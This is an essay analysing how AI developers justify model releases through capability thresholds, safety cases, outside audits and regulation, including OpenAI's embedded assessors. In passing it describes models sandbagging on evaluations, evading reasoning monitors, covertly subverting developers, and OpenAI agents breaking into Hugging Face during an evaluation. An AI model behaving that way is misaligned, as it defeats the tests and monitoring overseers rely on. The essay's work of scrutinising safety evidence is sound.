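By the time a company decides whether to release a model, it has benchmark scores, red-team reports, audits and some experience of internal use. To argue from these to a claim such as "the risk is low", it also has to decide which results matter, how bad a result would have to be to count against that claim, and whether safeguards make up for what the tests found. System cards usually describe the results in much more detail than these decisions.

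Many of the decisions involve a threshold, a level of capability at which the developer has said in advance it will take stronger precautions. Anthropic defines its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework.

### From a biology exercise to a release

In the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concludes that the model has not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on Zvi's blog thezvi, quotes much of the evidence. Experts used the model on two research tasks, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. No report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants (13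 of 16 on one task and 14 of 16 on the other) said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But the model often overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only loosely relevant.

Getting from these results to a release takes several more premises. Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Measured, using graders' opinions |
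| The tasks resemble the hard parts of making a novel weapon | Expert judgement |
| The teams got as much out of the model as a capable attacker would | Expert judgement |
| A model at the threshold would have done better than this | Expert judgement |
| Safeguards limit the help that the public version does give | Partly measured |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judgement about values as well as facts |

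The third premise looks doubtful because the teams reported significant operational problems that may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model, and a determined attacker might fix those problems.

The premise about what a model at the threshold would have scored is harder to assess. Zvi agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. The estimated time saving nearly doubled from one model to the next, yet the verdict stayed the same. That verdict may well be right, but Anthropic had not fixed a number in advance, so no result would have forced the company to change it.

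Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic also changed the wording of the threshold, from significantly helping threat actors to substituting for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a revision in its policy and a clarification in the system card. Zvi calls it a weakening, because the new threshold is harder to cross. If a model lets experts do three weeks' work in two days, it is much easier to argue that the model doesn't replace them than that it doesn't significantly help them.

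The case for release depends on safeguards. Fable 5.2, the version for the general public, has classifiers that block most biology research tasks. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, while Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The classifiers could be stopping fewer harmless requests or missing more harmful ones. To support its claim, Anthropic has to show separately that attacks are no more likely to succeed.

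### Safe because it can't

The CB-2 argument is a version of an older argument that a model is safe in some respect because it can't do the dangerous thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) break it into steps in *Declare and Justify*. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design test tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model fails, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous capability.

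Inferring that a model is safe because it fails a test requires three assumptions. Any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the test, evaluators have thought of every relevant way to cause harm, and they have brought out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could, at least in principle, justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while members of the public get only monitored access. For a model that might cause harm on its own, they see no way at present to justify the assumptions, because it might find a route no human has considered or deliberately underperform.

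If every dangerous model can do the test task, a model that fails is not dangerous. Passing doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, because many harmless models might pass too. So as models improve and start to pass, developers lose the argument for safety before anyone has shown that the models are dangerous. Developers can write a harder test, but a harder task is less likely to be one that every dangerous model can do. For example, a model that can't break into a fully updated web browser may still be able to break into a hospital running ten-year-old software.

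Developers also try to predict when future models will become dangerous by testing for precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict how long the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one. If a dangerous capability follows its precursor by three months and the developer trains a new model every four months, both may first appear in the same model.

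Anthropic sometimes avoids repeating the whole argument by comparing a new model with an old one. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, it concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier. In its July card for Opus 5, it made a similar argument about alignment. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low risk, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning properties. This approach is reasonable and saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. A model that is no more capable overall may still be more capable in the one area that matters.

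The Mythos 5.2 card likewise presents its alignment argument as a set of changes to an earlier one. Zvi likes the format but worries that Anthropic will keep relying on an old argument for too long by dismissing each change as small. Ten successive 20% increases would multiply the risk by about six, even though each release would look much like the one before.

### When the developer concedes the capability

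In its November 2026 card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI argues mostly from safeguards rather than from the models' inability to cause harm. The company determined that both versions, Astra and Sol, meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry, as quoted by thezvi, and then described the safeguards it applied. OpenAI argued similarly for releasing GPT-5.6. It treated the models as High in cybersecurity and biology and said that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risks.

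For Astra and Sol, the uncertain premise is now that the safeguards will stop people from getting the model to do something harmful, rather than that the model can't do it. This is a claim about attackers, classifiers and monitoring, and testers can support it only by trying to break the safeguards. OpenAI reports that jailbreak resistance got worse during testing and that it adjusted what the models refuse. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but readers also need to know how often attacks succeeded after the adjustment.

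The advantage of conceding a capability is that a developer who turns out to be wrong has only wasted money on safeguards and annoyed some users. But the developer still has to argue from inability at the next level up. To treat GPT-6.2 as High but not Critical in biology, for example, OpenAI has to argue that the models can't do whatever would count as Critical.

### A threshold with a number

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic plans to be monitoring its own AI development by then, and to have made its models harder to steal.

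The argument can be hard to check even when the threshold is a number, such as 2. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic estimates that progress is 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the company refitted its statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. It still wrote that it did not believe use of Mythos 5.2 was accelerating its research by a factor of 2.

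Anthropic's position has some merit, because the threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, and some of the acceleration may have other causes. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.88, its contribution is a factor of about 1.7, or 2.02 at the top of the interval. Anthropic also had a stronger internal model at the time, so some of the acceleration may not have come from Mythos 5.2.

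The estimate also depends on which models are counted. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR put the ratio at 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, after including the newer internal models. Even with those models included, the ratio measures progress only on benchmarks.

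So "probably below 2" was defensible. But the threshold exists to trigger precautions, and whether to take them also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that taking needless precautions would do one unit of harm and failing to take necessary ones would do ten. The company should then take precautions whenever the probability of being over the threshold exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If we treat the refits as rough probabilities, that probability was about 32%.

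The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration, and it based this statement on what it expected from future models. The filing and the system card can both be true, but someone who read only the system card would have had a very different idea of the company's position, and no new test result explains the difference.

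A model can also cross an early-warning threshold without posing a high risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

For an earlier version of this argument, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at answering such questions accurately. In more recent figures reported by the Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while benchmark progress had roughly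 doubled. These answers don't show whether staff are overestimating their productivity or are much faster at work that doesn't limit the company's progress.

### What readers can check

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests for dangerous capabilities and concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims. The models often seemed to do well on the tests, and the companies rarely explained why the results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI argued that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, but one model had solved 70% of the challenges and OpenAI did not say what score it would consider dangerous.

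He also suspected that the companies weren't getting their models to perform as well as they could on tests. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research, then about 0.72 after allowing several attempts. On part of another research test, Anthropic got 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, though Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable. An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability fails if the tests understate its abilities by that much.

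Later cards address some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the evaluations OpenAI used to assess each threshold and for "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least see which tests the decision rests on. Anthropic set a numerical research threshold and published an estimate with an interval. For biology and cybersecurity, Zvi complained in November 2026, almost exactly as Stein-Perlman had in 2025, that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed its mind.

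Stein-Perlman also doubted that such results would affect companies' decisions much. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against this, though it followed tests of the model's behavior rather than its capabilities.

Many reports omit even the basic counts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur examined nine disclosures and found only one measured outcome with an exact numerator and denominator. Without both, a reader can't calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate. "No harmful answers" could mean none in 50 or none in 50,000. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% in the first case and 0.006% in the second.

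Developers withhold some evidence because they consider it too sensitive. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about acceleration but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

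That is a real drawback of openness, but the need to keep methods secret doesn't explain why developers state their conclusions vaguely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet accelerating its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Publishing an estimate of "about 2" would not have helped a competitor.

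### Writing the argument down

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in 2024, and developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind now mention safety cases in their policies.

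A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good one also lists the doubts that would defeat the argument if they were correct.

The claim is that public access to a model will not enable anyone without laboratory training to grow a dangerous pathogen in the first six months after release. The evidence is a trial in which 40 untrained volunteers, using a version of the model that never refuses, spent eight weeks trying to grow a harmless microbe that requires similar skills. None succeeded. The argument is that an untrained person would have to learn those skills from the model to grow the pathogen, and that anyone who could learn them could also have grown the harmless microbe.

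Several doubts could defeat this:

- Forty volunteers are few. Their failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 7%, so if 500 people tried, as many as 36 might succeed.
- The harmless microbe may be harder to grow than the pathogen.
- Users may find better ways to work with the model during the six months.
- Someone may not need the skills at all, because they can pay a technician who has them and doesn't know what the work is for.

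The argument is weakest at the last of these, the claim that everyone has to do the laboratory work themselves. More volunteers would lower the 7%, and a biologist can compare the two microbes, but no number of failed attempts in a laboratory can show that people have no other route. Barnett and Thiergart make this point about necessary conditions. To address it, the developer would have to study how people might get others to do the work, which depends on suppliers and contractors rather than on the model.

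We can also ask how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Suppose experts give the four doubts probabilities of 5%, 10%, 10% and 15%, in the order listed. However the doubts are related, the chance that at least one of them is right can't exceed the sum, so the argument holds with a probability of at least

$$1-(0.05+0.10+0.10+0.15)=60\%.$$

If the doubts are independent, the argument has about a 65% chance of holding, though the claim could still be true if the argument fails. Each step looked fairly likely to hold by itself, and a reader who saw only the trial's result would probably have guessed a much higher chance.

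Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. In AI, researchers mostly write it after training to justify a release, and the system counts as safe because the developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They also criticise a published example that offers evidence for a claim with no argument connecting the two.

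In the invented example, they would presumably ask what the developer did before the trial, such as whether it removed dangerous biology from the pretraining text. Evidence that it did would strengthen the safety case. But the comparison with engines is limited, because nobody can calculate how removing a set of documents changes a language model's abilities. The developer would have to test the model again to find out, so evidence from development can add to test results but can't yet replace them.

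Researchers also disagree about whether writing safety cases improves people's thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, argues that it makes people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call a version of this problem "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms what its authors had already decided. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. Still, someone whose job is to argue that the model is dangerous has more reason to look for dangers the safety case missed than someone whose job is to get the model released.

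### Evidence that shares an assumption

A developer may report in a system card that a model passed a benchmark, a red-team exercise and an expert trial, and conclude that three kinds of evidence agree. The second and third results add less support if all three checks could be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Each check misses the capability 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If $M$ is the probability that every check misses it, the chance that the model has the capability after passing them all is

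$$\frac{0.1\,M}{0.1\,M+0.9}.$$

With three independent checks, $M=0.2^3=0.008$, and the chance falls from 10% to about 0.09%. If the checks always miss together, $M$ stays at 0.2 and the chance falls to 2.2%, however many checks are run.

Real checks usually lie somewhere in between. Suppose that with a probability of 10% all of them fail for a common reason, perhaps because the model deliberately underperforms or because nobody knows the prompt that brings the capability out. Otherwise they are independent, each with a miss rate of one in nine, which keeps the overall miss rate of a single check at 20%. For $k$ checks, this gives

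$$M=0.1+0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{k}.$$

| Checks passed | Independent | 10% chance of a common failure | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 1 in 90 million | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The figures in the middle column barely fall after the second check, because the chance of a common failure sets a lower limit on them. A developer in that position would do better to spend its money on reducing the chance that the shared assumption fails than on an eleventh check. Halving the chance of a common failure from 10% to 5% would reduce the lower limit from 1.1% to about 0.55%.

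According to Zvi's account of the Mythos 5.2 card, the model has become better at acting covertly, and Anthropic concedes that advances in capability weaken some of the claims in its alignment argument. Anthropic says its conclusions are nevertheless overdetermined, meaning that the remaining reasons are sufficient by themselves. That is true if those reasons don't depend on the weakened assumption. But a model that is better at hiding what it does could make audits, transcript reviews and live monitoring less reliable at the same time.

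Anthropic uses sources of evidence that fail in different ways. Help Net Security lists monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. For instance, transcripts of real work remain informative even if the model recognises every artificial test, though someone still has to notice any bad behaviour in them.

OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour by its models and monitoring as an additional layer. It extended monitoring to all tool use by GPT-6 Astra's outside customers. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If the alignment tests and the monitor both rely on that reasoning, a model that conceals its intentions there could pass the tests and evade the monitor.

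Developers can measure this kind of dependence by planting flaws in models. Suppose they build 200 flawed models, and the tests and the monitor each miss 40. If the misses were independent, about eight models would get past both. If 30 get past both, the monitor catches only a quarter of the models that the tests miss, even though it catches 80% of flawed models overall.

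## Who checks these claims, and what evidence do laws accept?

Developers run most of the tests, write most of the safety arguments based on them, and decide how much of either to publish. An outsider who wants to check a safety claim therefore depends on laws that require developers to test or disclose something, or on auditors to whom developers give access.

### What the rules require

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". They must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't name a benchmark or set a maximum failure rate.

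The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, says much more about evidence. Signatories set their own limit in advance on how much systemic risk they will accept, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Their evaluations should try hard to bring out what a model can do, and should reduce the chance that the model deceives the testers, for example by sandbagging. Signatories also bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find qualified ones.

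| Rule | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk limits set in advance, thorough elicitation, outside evaluators | Voluntary |
| California's SB-53 | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
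| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Six companies signed in September 2026, with no legal force |

None of these rules requires developers to guarantee that a model is safe. SB-53 comes closest to regulating safety claims directly, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer who honestly and reasonably estimates that a risk is low has not broken that rule if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

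The accord is the only one of the five that makes an outside auditor a central requirement, and the only one with no law behind it. It may still have had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new outside assessments support its commitments under the accord. The article also reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit like this can examine what a company did after its tests missed something, which few evaluations cover.

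Many rules elsewhere do not require developers to do any testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 30 provisions that make a national authority responsible for evaluation. Another 23 set up safety institutes, testing programmes or toolkits without requiring anyone to use a particular method. Draft bills in Nigeria and Kenya would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, an idea borrowed from financial regulation.

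### Do laws demand more than tests can show?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that rules now ask for more than behavioural assurance can show. By behavioural assurance they mean evidence from what a model says and does, mainly evaluations and red teaming. They think rules now call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and has only limited catastrophic capabilities. Behavioural tests can't verify that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that hides one during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

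They compiled 21 regimes, of which 17 are rules that at least 13 jurisdictions adopted or strengthened after 2019. The other four are for comparison and include a vetoed California bill, SB-1047, and the companies' own frameworks. For each regime they compared two levels of access:

- the level that the evidence accepted under the regime assumes, from watching behaviour, through reading documents, to examining the model's internals
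- the level that evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

A regime is rated green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if carefully controlled access could give them enough, and red if they would need access that nobody provides at scale. Of seven main cases, Article 55 and four others were rated amber, and SB-53 was rated red. Singapore's testing scheme was rated partly green because many of its claims concern properties that a test can measure, like bias and robustness.

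The colours don't follow reliably from the two levels. Seth and Sankarapu list the same accepted evidence (behaviour and documents) for SB-53 as for Article 55, yet they code one red and the other amber. For the Council of Europe's AI convention, they list only behavioural evidence, which evaluators can already collect, and still code it amber. They explain that a regime contains several claims, some of which need deeper access, and that the coding is partly a judgement about what verifiers ought to be able to get. That's reasonable, but it means the colours largely describe what good evidence for a claim would require, not what a law demands. They also checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts.

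The wording of the laws gives limited support to Seth and Sankarapu's claim. Article 55 requires developers to look for risks and reduce them, but does not mention hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu also distinguish between what satisfies a law and what an outsider could verify, and they accept that a company may comply by documenting its own process. In the study of twenty jurisdictions, tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear only four times, in two jurisdictions. If lawmakers generally demanded proof that models will stay under control, such tests would probably be more common.

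The Code of Practice supports them better. It requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, and it's hard to judge that risk acceptable without some view about whether the model has hidden goals. The planted-flaw experiments show that the evidence for such a view is weak. So a conscientious signatory needs more evidence than behavioural tests can provide, though no rule specifies how much more.

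Seth and Sankarapu want lawmakers to state what each kind of evidence can establish, and propose a voluntary pilot that would add evidence from inside the model. A developer would make a claim such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with bioweapons" and support it with three measurements. First, the developer would use a linear probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether a prompt calls for a refusal. Second, it would disable the parts of the model thought to cause refusals and check that refusals drop. Third, it would compare the model before and after safety training to check that the training produced the refusal mechanism. An independent verifier would rerun all three measurements in a secure computing environment and publish the result, pass or fail.

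This would be useful, but the pilot covers only claims that someone can confirm or refute with a set of test cases. That excludes the claim that motivated the paper, "This model has no hidden objectives." Seth and Sankarapu say that if the pilot can't produce reproducible evidence, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

### What an audit would involve

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor might examine a model's internals, training process and use of computing power, read records of decisions, and interview staff. To protect secrets, the company could show some material only to a few auditors working on its premises.

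Such an audit would cover the company as well as the model. A test of a released chatbot can't show whether a thief could copy its parameters, whether managers ignored a warning, or what a more capable model is doing inside the company.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend it for all advanced developers. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more non-public information and less reliance on what the company says. They think the third and fourth aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. (That would still leave the possibility that the model had deceived the company.)

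An auditor with full access may still be lenient with a paying client. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would supervise the auditors, as in American accounting. Auditors would also choose their own measures of success, and their conclusions would lapse once the underlying assumptions no longer held. Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the practical problems well but also have an interest in more audits being done.

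The outside testing of early 2026 fell well short of this. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote the public report, but the companies had to approve any non-public information in it. Readers can't tell how much the companies' approval changed either document.

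### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to work on, along with seven principles. One principle was that the company should get time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

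OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company. The table summarises their tasks, based mostly on passages of the announcement that thezvi quotes and on the assessors' own accounts.

| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would the safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
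| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing tests miss? | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected evaluations and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What can interpretability reveal about models during training? | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own software |

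Goodfire's role is closest to ordinary consulting, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

Apollo Research has the most ambitious task. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer must be able to make to continue safely: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests suggest no tendency to do so, that models never attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) turns these claims into questions for the work at OpenAI.

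It is hard to establish in four months of work that a model never attempted subversion. If Apollo drew 30,000 sessions of internal use at random, could recognise every attempt, and found none, the upper bound on the rate would be about 1 in 10,000. Ten million sessions could therefore still contain up to 1,000 attempts. Interviews and training records might justify more confidence, but the conclusion would then depend on which people and records OpenAI makes available.

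UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest others. Suppose five of 200 researchers know about a problem and Apollo interviews 20. If Apollo picked the 20 at random, it would have about a 41% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If OpenAI picks them, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%, and a reader of the report can't calculate it.

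OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from what it publishes, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

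Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the assessment's conditions. Transluce takes no payment, controls the text of its report, and will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the public version describes no serious problem, outsiders won't know whether Transluce found none or found one in an unreleased model.

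Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism of the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees. She says assessors need to interview employees because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

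Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff and sets different terms for each organisation. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) thezvi points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which was supposed to be a main purpose of embedded evaluators. The kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would check this.

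The scope may have narrowed further by December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, Apollo probably won't be able to answer at least the question about internal use.

Transluce's statement alone shows that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. But the arrangement is better than what METR had in June, when OpenAI had to approve the whole post. Apollo and Transluce can now report what they weren't allowed to see, so readers can discount their conclusions accordingly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is also fairly modest about outside testing, calling it "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

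### Why imperfect tests came to count as safety

Spelda and Stritecky use a theory from security studies to explain why governments and the public accept safety claims based on alignment training and red teaming, even if these methods can't guarantee safety. The political scientist Didier Bigo and others studied how officials manage fears about migration or terrorism. In their account, professionals develop routines for managing a risk, and carrying out those routines gives them the standing to say what is secure, a process called securitization.

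Applied to AI, the process begins when a company admits that its present methods have limits and announces a research programme to address them. Meanwhile, it trains the model on human preferences and hires red teams, which gives it concrete work to show. Officials who need to respond to public worry then write these activities into policy. Eventually, people come to think of a safe model as one that has undergone this training and testing. Spelda and Stritecky's main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave red teaming a prominent place. They conclude that the order accepted alignment and red teaming as sufficient for safety. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

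A less suspicious explanation is that regulators know the evidence is imperfect and accept it anyway, as they do for medicines and aircraft. The legal texts mostly support this explanation. Article 55 of the AI Act requires testing and risk reduction, rather than the "safety guarantees" that Spelda and Stritecky, citing the Act, say policymakers demand. Biden's order required developers of powerful models to report their red-team results to the government, but it did not declare those results good enough. Lawmakers also required reports of serious incidents, which they would have had less reason to do if they thought that passing the tests made a model safe.

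Seth and Sankarapu doubt the comparison with aircraft, because engineers understand how aircraft fail and physics limits the conditions aircraft meet. Another difference is that regulators decide what evidence is sufficient for aircraft and medicines, and can refuse approval. Under the Code of Practice, developers choose the level of risk they find acceptable, and SB-53 has them publish their own thresholds. A regulator who knowingly accepts imperfect evidence would normally want to specify how imperfect it may be.

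California's legislation also gives the political account some support. According to Seth and Sankarapu, SB-1047 would have required third parties to judge whether models were safe, and required developers to be able to shut them down. SB-53 dropped both requirements and relied on disclosure, which industry welcomed as more flexible. They also say it dropped civil penalties, but SB-53 does have penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But lobbying could explain this outcome without any theory of securitization. The political account seems most convincing about who gets to define an adequate test, and least convincing when it implies that lawmakers mistook testing for proof.

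### Wider participation

Spelda and Stritecky suggest that, until better tools exist, the people affected by a model should have more influence over how developers train and test it. They cite evidence that the preferences used in training represent only some social groups, and note that red teams consist largely of crowdworkers and of experts from universities and AI companies. They also support legal protection for outside researchers who test commercial models, and regularly updated public reports on the reward models used in training.

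More varied testers would probably find more failures. A debt adviser, for example, might notice dangerous advice about missed rent that a chemist would never think to ask for. But participation can't tell a developer what to do when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to a sensitive question and 40% prefer another. A reward model that learns this split exactly gives the two answers scores that differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. If the language model starts with even odds and the drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.2, optimal training raises the odds to

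$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.2}=1.5^5\approx 7.6,$$

and the model gives the majority's answer 88% of the time. Recruiting a more representative group would make the 60% more accurate without protecting the other 40%. Spelda and Stritecky recognise this problem, and ask companies to explain how they combine conflicting preferences.

### Narrower models

As an alternative to general-purpose models, they also propose many small models that each do one kind of work. These would have up to about 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on an expensive home computer. LinkedIn built a model of this size to match candidates with jobs and explain the matches, and its developers reported results as good as or better than GPT-4o's at lower cost. Microsoft researchers trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters that beat GPT-4 Turbo at turning plain requests into code for managing the supply of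 hardware to the company's data centres. Researchers also adapted Llama 2 for chip design, and their best version matched or beat a larger general-purpose model on individual tasks, though at 13 billion parameters it was slightly over the limit.

A developer can define a correct answer much more precisely when a model has a narrow job. If the hardware model may produce only a few kinds of command, an ordinary program can reject everything else, which provides a kind of guarantee that nobody can give for a chatbot. Past requests are also a better guide to future ones, so a random sample of them makes a more trustworthy test. An agency that already regulates hiring could oversee the hiring model without becoming expert in everything a chatbot might discuss.

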